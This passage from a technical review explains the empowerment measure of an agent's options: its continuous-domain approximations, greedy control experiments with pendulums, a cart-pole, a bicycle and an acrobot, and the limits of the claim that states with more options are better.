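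Daubt and Redder use the volume to train simulated robots to avoid collisions. They multiply the reward for approaching a target by log(cV), where V is the volume that the robot can reach without hitting anything and c is a "safety coefficient". This coefficient brings back the choice of a noise level, because subtracting a constant for the noise from log V is equivalent to multiplying V by a constant. Changing c would not affect a ranking by volume alone, but it does affect the product. On 100 randomly generated courses, a drone trained without the volume term succeeded 82% of the time. With the term, drones succeeded 89% of the time for c = 10, 92% for c = 1 and 99% for c = 0.5.

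### False differences from rounding

Instead of adding noise, one can divide the continuous readings into bins and calculate empowerment as for any discrete channel. This can create differences between places that are really the same. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent on a uniform line that can move by 0.2 at each step, with a programmer who rounds its position to the nearest integer. If the agent can step left, step right or stay, its empowerment is:

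| Steps | Starting at 1.0 | Starting at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |

From 1.0, one step leads to 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, which all round to 1. From 1.5, it leads to 1.3, 1.5 or 1.7, which round to 1, 2 and 2. An agent looking one step ahead would therefore prefer the borders between bins. With three steps the preference reverses, because the agent can reach positions that round to 0, 1 and 2 from 1.0, but only 1 and 2 from 1.5.

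These values would be correct for an agent whose sensor reports only whole numbers, because the borders between readings would be real features of its body. If the programmer chose the bins only to make the calculation possible, the values are artefacts. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation everywhere avoids this problem. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent's one-step empowerment is about 0.49 bits at every point on the line.

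Smaller bins reduce the artefact but leave fewer sample readings in each bin. As with the robot dog, this can make the estimate too high, and in the extreme case the estimate reaches its maximum in every state. Programmers can also adjust the widths so that each bin receives about the same number of readings. Salge and colleagues advise doing this once and using the same bins for every state, because values calculated with different bins are not comparable.

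*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, by Jung, Polani and Stone, describes a Monte Carlo method that uses a finite list of actions but does not sort sensor readings into bins. For each action sequence, a model of the world predicts a probability distribution over results, usually a Gaussian. The method replaces the integrals in D(a) with averages over random samples from these distributions, then uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best weights for the sequences. It can handle curved and irregular effects, but it is slow because it compares every sample with the predictions for every sequence. With 125 sequences and 200 samples for each, a single state requires 125 × 125 × 200, or about 3.1 million, probability calculations. Sampling also introduces random error. In one test, a simulated bicycle stayed upright from one starting position but fell from its mirror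 image, and the difference disappeared with more samples.

### A linear channel with Gaussian noise

If the readings depend linearly on the actions, a formula can replace the sampling. Let

S = TA + Z,

where A is a list of numbers, such as the force that the agent applies at each step, and S is a list of sensor readings. The matrix T gives the change in each reading per unit of each action. Z is Gaussian noise, independent of the actions, with variance N in every reading. A power constraint limits the actions: the sum of their squares may be at most P on average.

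For example, suppose an agent pushes a puck that slides without friction. The first push changes the puck's velocity by a₁ and the second by a₂, and the puck moves for one unit of time after each push. The pushes change the final position by 2a₁ + a₂ and the final velocity by a₁ + a₂, so the rows of T are (2, 1) and (1, 1).

With only one action and one reading, T is a single number σ, the gain. The variance of S is then at most σ²P + N. A Gaussian distribution has the largest differential entropy for a given variance v, namely ½ log₂ (2πev). The capacity is therefore

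C = ½ log₂ [2πe(σ²P + N)] − ½ log₂ (2πeN) = ½ log₂ (1 + σ²P/N).

With several actions and readings, every action may affect every reading. A singular value decomposition separates them:

1. Write T = UΣVᵀ. The matrices U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ stretches along separate axes by the gains σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which are called singular values.
2. Describe the actions in rotated coordinates, A′ = VᵀA, and do the same for the readings, S′ = UᵀS, and the noise, Z′ = UᵀZ.
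3. In these coordinates, the channel is S′ = ΣA′ + Z′. Each action coordinate affects only one reading coordinate: S′ᵢ = σᵢA′ᵢ + Z′ᵢ.
4. Rotation loses no information and leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The noise also keeps the same distribution, because it was equally strong in all directions.

The result is a set of independent sub-channels, each with its own gain. If the agent spends power Pᵢ on sub-channel i, the total capacity is

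C = max Σᵢ ½ log₂ (1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ/N), where the powers Pᵢ add up to P.

The gain is squared because power scales with the square of the signal, so doubling an effect quadruples its variance. Salge and colleagues omit the square on σᵢ in their review, as do Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, for the quantities they call singular values.

If the noise is stronger in some directions or correlated between readings, one can first transform the readings so that the noise is equally strong in every direction. This requires some noise in every direction. If the agent's actions affected a direction with no noise, the agent could put its power there and the channel's capacity would be infinite.

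### Water-filling

The remaining task is to divide the power. An additional unit of power on sub-channel i increases the capacity at a rate proportional to

1 / (Pᵢ + N/σᵢ²).

At the best division, this rate is equal for all the sub-channels in use, since the agent could otherwise gain by moving power from one to another. The sum Pᵢ + N/σᵢ² must therefore have the same value μ for all of them, and

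Pᵢ = μ − N/σᵢ², or zero if this is negative.

The method is called water-filling because it distributes power the way water fills a tank with an uneven floor. The floor has height N/σᵢ² at sub-channel i, and the water rises to level μ. Power goes first to the sub-channels with the highest gain, where the floor is lowest, and a sub-channel whose floor is above μ gets none.

Take two sub-channels with σ₁² = 4 and σ₂² = 1, noise N = 1 and total power P = 1. The floors are at 0.25 and 1. If both are under water, (μ − 0.25) + (μ − 1) = 1, so μ = 1.125. The powers are 0.875 and 0.125, and the capacity is

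C = ½ log₂ (1 + 4 × 0.875) + ½ log₂ (1 + 0.125) = 1.085 + 0.085 = 1.17 bits.

| Power on the stronger sub-channel | Power on the weaker one | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.161 bits |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.170 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.085 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 bits |

The weaker sub-channel is worth using only if the total power is above 0.75, the difference between the two floors. Using the gains 2 and 1 without squaring them would give powers of 0.75 and 0.25 and a capacity of only 0.82 bits.

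For the puck, the squared gains are 6.85 and 0.15. With the same noise and power, the agent should put all its power into the stronger sub-channel, which gives 1.49 bits. Empowerment is the same at every position and velocity because T is the same in every state, as it is in any linear world.

### Applying the formula to a world that is not linear

Empowerment can rank states only if T varies from one state to another. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore calculate a separate T for each starting state. They follow the path the world would take if the agent did nothing, and use the chain rule to work out how much a small change in each action would alter the final state. The method works for any smooth dynamics, as long as the actions are weak enough that their effects are roughly proportional to the size of the actions.

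Capacity also depends on where the noise enters. If it enters only through the motor, the dynamics amplify it as much as they amplify the action. In one dimension, the sensor reading is σ(A + W), where σ is the gain, A the action and W the motor noise, and the gain cancels out of the capacity. With an action power of 3 and a motor noise variance of 1, the capacity is 1 bit for any nonzero gain. Adding sensor noise with a variance of 1 lowers the capacity to 0.66 bits for a gain of 1 and 0.995 bits for a gain of 10. For this reason, Tiomkin and colleagues consider noise in the final observation essential for comparing states.

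Shah and colleagues applied the linear Gaussian form to their flock in 2026, treating the other agents' actions as additional noise. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) calculate T along the path of a planned action sequence instead of the path without action. In a linear world this would make no difference, because shifting all the actions by a constant doesn't change the information they carry. In a nonlinear world, the plan leads along a different path, where the actions may have larger effects. An agent can therefore use the formula to choose between plans as well as states.

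### Where the linear approximation fails

The linear approximation can miss options entirely. Suppose the reading is A² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At A = 0 the slope is zero, so the linear formula gives 0 bits. But the agent can choose A = 0 to get a reading near 0 or A = 1 to get a reading near 1, and that choice conveys almost 1 bit.

Contact with objects causes a similar error. An agent a short distance from a box cannot move it with an infinitesimal action, so if T comes from the slope at zero, the box adds nothing to empowerment until the agent touches it. But on the grid, empowerment rose as soon as the agent could reach the box within its horizon. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment is particularly good at detecting such sudden new options, and that the linear Gaussian approximation makes them less distinct.

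The linear formula can also overestimate empowerment. Suppose an action moves a pointer by an amount equal to the action's value, but the pointer stops at −1 and +1, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With P = 100, the formula gives 6.64 bits at the centre. The true value is less than 2.6 bits, because most of the larger actions push the pointer against a stop. Longer time steps let the agent look further ahead, but they also cause errors because its actions have more time to produce effects that are not proportional to their size.

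The power constraint may describe the agent badly even when the world is linear. The best action distribution under this constraint is Gaussian, so about one action in twenty has a magnitude more than twice the square root of the average power. A real motor usually has a hard limit instead. Salge and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can accelerate at between −4 and +10 m/s². They chose the power constraint because it makes the problem solvable, and in 2013 they knew of no direct method for hard limits with several actions and correlated noise.

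A hard limit on the action changes the solution, even with one action and one reading. *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems* (Abbott and Machta, 2017) studies an input confined to an interval, with Gaussian noise. The best distribution uses a finite number of separate settings, although the agent could choose any value in the interval. If the interval is short compared with the noise, the distribution puts substantial weight on the two ends. As the interval gets longer, the capacity grows like the logarithm of its length measured in standard deviations of the noise. The number of settings K grows faster than the length, and the capacity approaches ¾ log₂ K. In such a case, a finite list of actions, such as the Monte Carlo method uses, can therefore give the full empowerment, but only if it contains the right actions. Chung and colleagues still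 list better estimators, free of the linear Gaussian assumptions, among the advances needed for more complex systems.

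## Pendulums and pole balancing

Empowerment gives each state a score but does not determine which action an agent takes, so researchers have to add a rule for choosing actions. The usual rule is greedy empowerment maximization, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest expected empowerment in the next state.

### From scores to actions

In a deterministic world, each action leads to one next state. The agent calculates the empowerment of each of these states and takes the action that leads to the highest value. In a noisy world, an action may lead to several states, so the agent averages their scores:

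G(a) = Σ p(r′|r,a) Eₙ(r′), summed over the possible next states r′.

It then takes the action with the largest G(a). In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues point out that this average differs from the empowerment of the averaged dynamics. If an action puts the agent at random into one of the two rooms whose buttons have opposite effects on the lamp, G(a) is 1 bit, but the averaged channel has a capacity of 0 bits. G(a) therefore assumes that the agent will know where it has ended up.

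With continuous states and actions, the agent can only approximate this rule. It may score a few sampled next states, or just the average next state, and it can try only some of the possible actions. If it compares only full force forwards, no force and full force backwards, it may miss a better force in between.

Greedy maximization also doesn't maximize an agent's total empowerment over time, because it compares only the n-step empowerment of the possible next states.

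### A pole on a cart

Klyubin and colleagues tested the rule in 2008 on pole balancing, a standard problem in control engineering. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a straight track, and a controller has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart. Engineers normally specify this goal, but here the controller used only empowerment.

The simulated cart weighed 1 kg, and the pole weighed 0.1 kg and was 1 m long. The agent could push with a force of 10 N in either direction, and each push lasted 0.06 seconds. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten pushes. After the last push, the sensor read only the pole's angle, sorted into 101 equal bins of about 1.8° from horizontal on one side to horizontal on the other, so empowerment could be at most log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. Because small differences at the start can grow, the team represented each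 starting state by 625 slightly different ones and averaged their results.

When the pole started at rest, empowerment was highest with the pole upright. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero, because the pole then fell to the same position and stayed there whatever the sequence of pushes.

When the team also varied the pole's starting speed, some states scored 0.07 bits higher than the upright pole, which corresponds to about 5% more distinguishable results. In these states, the pole leans to one side but is swinging quickly towards the vertical, which lets the ten pushes produce a slightly wider range of final angles. The effect persisted when the team changed the parameters of the cart and pole, but disappeared when they replaced the cart with a motor at the base of the pole.

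An experimenter can start the simulation in one of these leaning states, but Klyubin and colleagues found that the agent cannot reach them by its own pushes. They compare these states to "Garden of Eden" states, which no earlier state of a system leads to.

The team then worked out the greedy choice for 301 × 301 combinations of angle and angular speed by calculating where each push would lead and choosing the one with the higher expected ten-step empowerment. An agent following these choices kept the pole balanced except in two regions where the pole was already certain to fall. The agent looked at most eleven pushes ahead, and its rule did not refer to the vertical.

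The agent therefore balances the pole because empowerment is high near the vertical and the dynamics keep the agent out of the few states where it is higher. Ranking the states by empowerment alone would have predicted slightly wrongly where the agent would settle. The result also depends on the sensor. Since the agent senses only the angle, empowerment gives it no reason to keep the cart in one place, and the same choices balance the pole on a cart that is already moving along the track.

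### A pendulum, a bicycle and a handstand

A pole that starts near the vertical only has to stay there. Jung, Polani and Stone, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, set the greedy agent harder problems, using their Monte Carlo method to calculate the scores:

| Task | Actions at each step | Sequences compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that starts hanging down | Torque of −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5 Nm | 125 (three steps) | Swung up and stayed upright |
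| Bicycle moving at 10 km/h | Shift weight 2 cm to either side, turn the handlebar either way, or do neither | 125 (three steps) | Stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting states |
| Acrobot, a two-part swinging figure | Torque of −1 or +1 Nm at the middle joint, or a ready-made "balance" action | 243 (five steps) | Swung up and held a handstand |

The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly. Gravity pulls on the 1 kg mass at the end of the 1 m rod with a torque of up to 9.81 Nm, so a 5 Nm motor can hold the pendulum no more than about 31° from its hanging position. To raise it higher, the agent has to build up speed by swinging it back and forth.

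The greedy agent did this, and braked in time to stop at the top. Jung, Polani and Stone compared it with a controller whose explicit goal was to reach the top as fast as possible. They calculated its best actions by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the goal through all the states. The two behaved almost identically, although the empowerment agent had no goal and looked only three steps ahead.

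The bicycle counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12°. After that, no action had any effect, so empowerment was zero. The team tried 143 starting states, with leans of up to 10° and various tipping speeds. Many of the agent's failures were falls that no rider could have prevented.

The acrobot resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can bend only at the hips. Full torque in one direction or the other is enough to swing it up, but keeping it in a handstand requires finer adjustments. The team therefore added the "balance" action, whose torque came from a conventional controller designed for the handstand. Far from the handstand, this action gives only full torque one way or the other. The experiment shows that empowerment was highest in the handstand and that the agent chose the balance action when it became useful, but not that the agent discovered how to balance.

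In all three tasks, the programmers supplied the laws of motion. In a further experiment with the pendulum, the agent had to learn them from its own movements, and it received a bonus for actions whose results it couldn't yet predict well. The simulation returned the pendulum to its hanging position every 500 steps, and the agent's behaviour became steady after 3 of these rounds. RMAX, a standard learning method that was given the explicit goal, needed between 23 and 165 rounds, depending on how finely it divided the states. Once trained, RMAX did somewhat better on that goal, which the empowerment agent didn't use.

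Factors other than empowerment also contributed to the difference in learning speed. The empowerment agent learned with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that generalizes from observed states to similar ones, while RMAX had to visit each cell of its grid separately. RMAX also had to find the goal. A fairer test would have given both agents the same kind of model.

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) replaced the short list of torques with a continuous range and trained a policy to seek empowerment. The policy reliably swung the pendulum up. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, propose a rival measure that rewards an agent for keeping a system in states that are unstable but still controllable. On standard robot-learning benchmarks, it outperformed earlier methods that use no external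 reward. It also led a simulated humanoid to right itself, a task on which the earlier methods failed.

### Why low scores do not stop the pendulum

An agent that always picks the best next state can get stuck at a local maximum, a state that scores higher than its neighbours but lower than some state further away. In the maze, such an agent moves to cells with higher and higher empowerment until every neighbouring cell scores lower. It then chooses "stay" at every step and never crosses a lower-scoring cell to reach a better one.

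The pendulum swings through states with lower empowerment on its way to the top, even though the agent always picks the best next state available. Salge and colleagues explain that the agent controls only the acceleration, so a moving pendulum will be at a different angle a moment later whatever the agent does. Sometimes every possible next state has lower empowerment than the current one, and the agent has to pick the least bad. The pendulum's speed then carries it to states from which it can climb higher.

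Momentum alone doesn't guarantee success, since it could just as easily carry the pendulum away from the best states. The scores also have to start rising far enough from the top for a short look-ahead to detect the increase. They do for the pendulum, perhaps because its motion is smooth, but in 2013 Salge and colleagues considered which systems have this property an open question. A pendulum hanging at rest has no momentum, so if that position were a local maximum, the agent could stay there as easily as in a cell of the maze.

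### When a stronger motor keeps the pendulum down

In *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) used the linear Gaussian formula to calculate the pendulum's empowerment for four successive pushes under a power limit P. Mapping empowerment across all the pendulum's states took less than a second, whereas the Monte Carlo method could take days.

Every hundredth of a simulated second, the agent considered several accelerations between full power in one direction and full power in the other, and predicted the state each would lead to if held for half a second. It then applied the one with the best predicted state until the next update. With a low power limit, the agent rocked the pendulum higher and higher and stopped it at the top. In one such run, the scores across all states ranged only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits, but these small differences were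 enough because the greedy rule uses only the ranking.

For a weak motor, the methods the team compared produced the same main features. The hanging position scored low, the upright position scored high, and a path of high scores led towards the top. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) also notes that an underpowered pendulum can controllably reach fewer states from the bottom than from the top.

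With a higher power limit, a new ridge of high scores appeared around the hanging position. The pendulum started there at rest, and the greedy agent left it there.

The reason is that a higher power limit can reverse the ranking of two states. The formula splits an agent's influence into independent sub-channels, and water-filling divides the available power between them. Take one state with squared gains of 5 and 0 and another with squared gains of 2 and 2, both with a noise variance of 1. In the first state, all the power goes to the only useful sub-channel. In the second, it divides equally. The capacities are

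C₁ = ½ log₂ (1 + 5P) and C₂ = 2 × ½ log₂ (1 + 2 × P/2) = log₂ (1 + P).

| Power limit P | Squared gains 5 and 0 | Squared gains 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 3 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 10 | 2.84 bits | 3.46 bits |

When the power P is small, the state with one strong sub-channel has higher empowerment. As P grows, each further increase adds less to that sub-channel's capacity, and having two sub-channels becomes more valuable. Once P is large, quadrupling it adds about 1 bit in the first state and 2 bits in the second.

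The pendulum's own equations show which position plays which part. Salge and colleagues also derive them for three pushes, the smallest number for which the scores depend on the starting state. If the time step and the ratio of gravity to length both equal 1, a push of one unit changes the final angle and angular speed by these amounts:

| Push | Starting upright | Starting from hanging |
|---|---|---|
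| First | Angle 2, speed 2 | Angle 2, speed 0 |
| Second | Angle 1, speed 1 | Angle 1, speed 1 |
| Third | Angle 0, speed 1 | Angle 0, speed 1 |

At the top, gravity amplifies the first push, but that push changes angle and speed together. At the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back and cancels the first push's effect on the speed, so the agent can set the angle with the first push and the speed with the third. The squared gains are about 10.5 and 0.5 at the top, and 5.3 and 1.7 at the bottom. With a noise variance of 1 and a power limit P of 0.5, empowerment is higher at the top, at 1.32 bits compared with 0.94 at the bottom. At P = 10, it is higher at the bottom, at 4.01 bits compared with 3.77 at the top. The ranking changes at about P = 3.4.

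Salge and colleagues leave out the square on the gains. This changes the power limit at which two states swap ranks, but not which state ranks higher at very low or very high power.

### A real change or a product of the settings?

A plausible physical explanation for the reversal is that an agent with a weak motor gains a lot from being where gravity amplifies its actions, while an agent with a strong motor can get anywhere from the bottom and doesn't need to balance first. In 2012, Salge and colleagues noticed that the reversal happened at roughly the motor power that let the pendulum reach every state without swinging back and forth. They suspected that it reflected a real change in the system, but did not prove this.

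The linear formula is least reliable when actions are large. In the three-push example, a power limit of 10 allows pushes that would typically turn the pendulum by more than half a circle, but the formula assumes that gravity's effect stays as it was at the starting angle. The scores also depend only on the ratio of power to noise, so cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.05 at P = 0.5 has the same effect as raising P to 10. A programmer who adds noise only to keep the values finite can therefore reverse the ranking just by choosing a different variance.

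Tiomkin and colleagues later studied only weak agents, to keep the problem interesting. Their pendulum, limited to a torque of 1 Nm, again swung up and stayed upright.

The length of the time step matters as much as the power limit. Salge and colleagues tried both at values from 0.1 to 1.5, and the pendulum either came to rest at the top, kept swinging or rotating, or stayed at the bottom. At every power limit, at least one time step led to rest at the top. The time step affects only how the agent calculates empowerment, not how the pendulum moves, so when the agent failed to reach the top, the cause was the calculated empowerment values and not a lack of power.

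When the time step was too short, the agent could not look far enough ahead to swing the pendulum properly. In the worst case, it pushed steadily upwards until gravity balanced the motor and the pendulum stopped at an angle. In other cases, it reached the top too fast to stop and went round again. When the time step was too long, errors in the linear approximation produced spurious ripples across the map.

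The agent also needs a good model of the pendulum. When Salge and colleagues estimated the effects of pushes from 625 evenly spaced trials per state, the map closely resembled the one from the exact equations. With 625 random trials, the pendulum still left the bottom, but the map was so noisy that it usually failed to settle at the top.

The same formula thus made one pendulum balance, rotate endlessly or stay still under different settings. The agent balanced without being told to, but only when someone had chosen a suitable horizon, noise level and power limit. Jung, Polani and Stone tuned their settings by trial and error, so their successes are good evidence that a short look-ahead can be enough to find and hold an unstable position, but much weaker evidence that an agent with arbitrary settings would do so.

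## Do more options make a better state?

A balanced pendulum looks like a success because people already consider upright the right place for it. It is less obvious that states with more empowerment are better in general. Klyubin and colleagues summed up the idea in 2005 as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". For anyone who doesn't know what to do, they considered it a good rule of thumb to seek status, power, money and control. The argument has three premises:

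1. The agent doesn't yet know which goals it will have.
2. A state from which it can reliably bring about more outcomes serves more of those possible goals.
3. Empowerment measures how many outcomes it can reliably bring about.

If nothing else distinguishes two states, the agent should therefore prefer the one with more empowerment.

Salge and colleagues call the benefit of having more options "preparedness" and see it as what people's preferences for being rich, healthy and free have in common. They treat empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's future reproductive success. These preferences are weak evidence, though, because people also dislike illness and prison for reasons unrelated to options.

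### Three hypotheses

In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues divided the claims made for empowerment into three hypotheses:

- **Behavioural:** organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment.
- **Evolutionary:** adaptation by natural selection increases an organism's empowerment.
- **AI:** empowerment gives artificial agents a motive that doesn't depend on any task but produces behaviour useful for many tasks.

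They wrote that neither their review nor the wider literature was conclusive for any of the three.

The behavioural hypothesis is only that organisms act "as if" they maximized empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues thought it unlikely that animals calculate empowerment, and suggested that evolution might have condensed it into drives such as hunger and pain avoidance. The evidence in 2013 was that simulated agents did things people find sensible, such as moving to the middle of a maze. This compares the simulations with human intuition, not with records of animal behaviour.

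Later studies observed people directly. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) summarizes work by Brändle and colleagues on Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Players seemed to prefer actions that gave them more options later. But the goal of the game is to make new things, so players who only wanted to do well might make the same choices. There is also evidence for other motives, such as a preference for tasks on which people expect to improve.

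*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) separates two ingredients of empowerment, control and variety. A two-way light switch gives control over only two results, while a dimmer gives control over many. In experiments with machines that offered control, variety or both, children and adults were sensitive to both ingredients. The hypothesis predicts this, but people would also respond this way if they valued control and variety without combining them as channel capacity does.

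The main evidence for the evolutionary hypothesis was a simulated evolution of sensors whose score already included empowerment. Salge and colleagues also point to cavefish that have lost their eyes in permanent darkness, but removing a sensor can never raise empowerment. The fish fit the hypothesis only if eyes take resources to maintain, and saving those resources could explain the loss by itself.

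In support of the AI hypothesis, the review cites successes such as pole balancing, but it warns that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek a goal state where empowerment is low. The choice of test problems may also favour the hypothesis. Engineers study balancing because a pole is hard to keep upright, whereas a pendulum hangs down without a controller. The Crafter agent in *Scaling Empowered Agents* is better evidence, because the game's designers had already chosen the achievements it unlocked, but the researchers helped it by counting only the inventory as the outcome.

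### When every outcome is equally likely to be the goal

The argument holds exactly under strong assumptions. Suppose the world is deterministic, the sensor has |S| possible states, and N of them are reachable in n steps. Someone then picks one of the |S| states as the goal, each with equal probability. The goal is reachable if it is one of the N, so

chance that the goal is reachable = N / |S| = 2ᴱ / |S|,

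where E is the agent's n-step empowerment. If the agent can stay where it is, as in the maze, this is also the chance of reaching the goal within n steps.

The maze has 100 cells, so the percentage chance that the agent can reach a random goal in time equals the number of cells it can reach. Each additional bit doubles this chance, and the five-step values of 3.46 and 5.52 bits correspond to chances of 11% and 46%.

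Even here, maximizing average empowerment may not maximize the chance of success. Suppose one move leads to a cell from which the agent can reach 20 cells, including that cell itself. Another leads with equal probability to a cell with 46 reachable cells or one with 4. Empowerment is the logarithm of these counts, so the first move gives 4.32 bits and the second an average of 3.76. The logarithm makes a greedy agent more cautious than the goal requires. It takes the first move, which gives it a 20% chance of reaching a random goal, although the second would give it an average chance of 25%.

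If some goals are more likely than others, an agent's chance of success is the total probability of the goals in its reachable set, so a smaller set can be better. An agent whose food always appears in a dead end should wait near the dead end, even if it can reach only 11 cells from there.

If everything reachable from state Y is also reachable from state X, then X is at least as good as Y for every possible goal, no matter how likely each goal is. This condition is a strict reading of "everything else being equal". In a deterministic world, empowerment always ranks such pairs correctly. But it also ranks pairs in which each state has options that the other lacks, and for those pairs the better state depends on the goals.

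### When results are uncertain

In a noisy world, an agent with goal s should choose the action sequence most likely to produce s. For a goal picked at random, its chance of success is

(1/|S|) Σₛ maxₐ p(s|a).

In a deterministic world this is N/|S| again. With noise, 2ᴱ/|S| is only a lower bound. To see why, recall that empowerment is an average of log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)]. An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so

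E ≤ log₂ Σₐ Σₛ p(a) p(s|a) × p(s|a)/p(s) ≤ log₂ Σₛ maxₐ p(s|a).

The second step replaces the last p(s|a) with its largest value over all actions, after which p(s) cancels.

For the lamp that obeys its switch 90% of the time, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 72%. Because of this gap, a switch with more empowerment can have a lower success rate. For example, a second switch might work only 60% of the time and, whenever it fails, leave the lamp off and show a warning light. If the sensor treats the warning light as a third reading, the second switch has 0.6 bits of empowerment and the first has 0.531. But someone who wants either the lamp on or the ordinary "off" reading succeeds 90% of the time with the first switch and 60% with the second. If the warning light is included as a third, equally likely goal, the first switch still has the higher average success rate, at 60% compared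 with 53%.

The second switch has more empowerment because its failures are recognizable, which means each success identifies the agent's choice with certainty. Capacity measures how much information the result gives about the action, which can differ from how often the agent gets the result it wants. The third premise can therefore fail even when every outcome could be a goal.

### Twenty lamp switches

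The second premise fails when most outcomes are not goals. In one room, an agent can see 20 lamps and has time to set each one with its own reliable switch. It can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, so its empowerment is 20 bits. In another room, an agent can only open a door or leave it shut, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If nobody will ever care about the lamps but someone may need the door open, the second room is better despite the agent's lower empowerment there.

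The calculation for random goals doesn't show that the panel makes a state better, because it assumes each of the million patterns is equally likely to matter. Klyubin and colleagues accepted a small version of this consequence in their example of the animal that keeps its flash in the dark even if the flash is useless.

A designer could leave the lamps out of the sensor, but would have to know that they don't matter. A defender of the slogan could instead point to the phrase "everything else being equal". Adding the panel to the room with the door does no harm, because the agent can still open the door. The panel is a problem only if the agent has to give up the door to get it. This reading is fair, but it makes the slogan much less useful, because an agent choosing where to go usually has to give up some options to gain others.

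### A pole that is supposed to fall

Klyubin and colleagues raised a related objection to their own pole-balancing experiment. Someone might want the pole to drop to the right, in which case balancing it achieves nothing. They replied that the upright position is still a good place to start, because the agent can easily let the pole fall to the right but can't raise a fallen pole. High empowerment is therefore "a good a priori guess" when the goal could turn out to be anything.

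Their equations support this reply. If the agent pushes the cart steadily to the left, an upright pole falls to the right during the eighth push, after less than half a second and within the ten-push horizon used to calculate empowerment. An upright pole can therefore end up balanced or fallen to either side within that horizon. Once the pole is horizontal, it stays there whatever the agent does, because a push turns the pole in proportion to the cosine of its angle from vertical, which is then zero.

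The upright position is the better start here, however likely each goal is, because it has all the fallen pole's options and more. This holds only if there is enough time. Three pushes tilt the upright pole by only about 12°, so if the request to drop it came with three pushes left, a pole already most of the way down would be a better start.

The reply also doesn't hold for every state with high empowerment. If the door locks behind an agent that enters the room with the lamp panel, its 20 bits of empowerment won't help it reach a goal elsewhere. The reply is also only about where to start, not what to do next. An agent that keeps maximizing empowerment will never let the pole fall, so it needs another rule for when to stop maximizing. In 2013, Salge and colleagues considered it an open question how to combine empowerment with explicit goals of this kind.

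Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon can account for some goals. Chasing prey takes time and energy, which lowers a predator's short-term empowerment, but eating prolongs its life and so raises its long-term empowerment. This could explain why an agent pursues things that keep it alive, but not why it should drop a pole. It also makes the behavioural hypothesis harder to test, because researchers who can choose the horizon after watching an animal can count either chasing or resting as maximizing empowerment.

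### From attaining goals to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how empowerment relates to success in reaching goals. In their model, a person has one of N possible goals, and a robot that doesn't know which one affects how the world responds to the person's actions. An observer watches the resulting path of world states. "Goal revelation" is the mutual information between the person's goal and this path. The quantities form a chain:

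floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to path ≤ empowerment.

The proof has three parts:

1. The observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal the path fulfilled. If no path can fulfil two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits the uncertainty left by a guess with a known error rate, turns this success rate into a minimum amount of goal revelation.
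2. The goal affects the path only through the person's actions. The path therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the directed information from actions to path.
3. The person's behaviour is one of the possible ways of acting. Empowerment is the maximum directed information over all of them, so it is at least as large.

If all N goals are equally likely and the person succeeds with average probability c, where c is at least 1/N, the floor is

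B = log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) log₂ (N − 1),

where H(c) is the entropy of a gamble with probabilities c and 1 − c. With two goals and a 90% success rate, B is 0.531 bits. This equals the capacity of the faulty lamp switch, whose failures always look like successes at the opposite goal. If the person always succeeds, B is log₂ N.

A person who can attain many goals therefore always has substantial empowerment. But the argument for keeping options open depends on the converse, that high empowerment means many attainable goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this can fail completely.

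The first counterexample resembles the lamp panel. A person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms, and there is also a board with seven switches. The robot decides whether the rooms or the switches will respond, and the person then has three steps. If the switches respond, the person can flip any one or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 paths. If the rooms respond, the person can enter any of the four at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout, which gives 13 paths.

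| What responds | Empowerment over the whole path | Empowerment over the final state | Goal revelation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven switches | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| The four rooms | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and make every goal unattainable. The researchers count whole paths, but the original definition, which counts only final states, gives the same ranking. The person can finish in 64 states with the switches, since any set of up to three can be flipped, but in only five places with the rooms. Adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit.

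The world in this example is artificial, and the robot can't make both the rooms and the switches respond. But the conditions are easy to meet, because most worlds have far more distinguishable states than anyone has goals. The researchers point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies.

### An interface with the wrong labels

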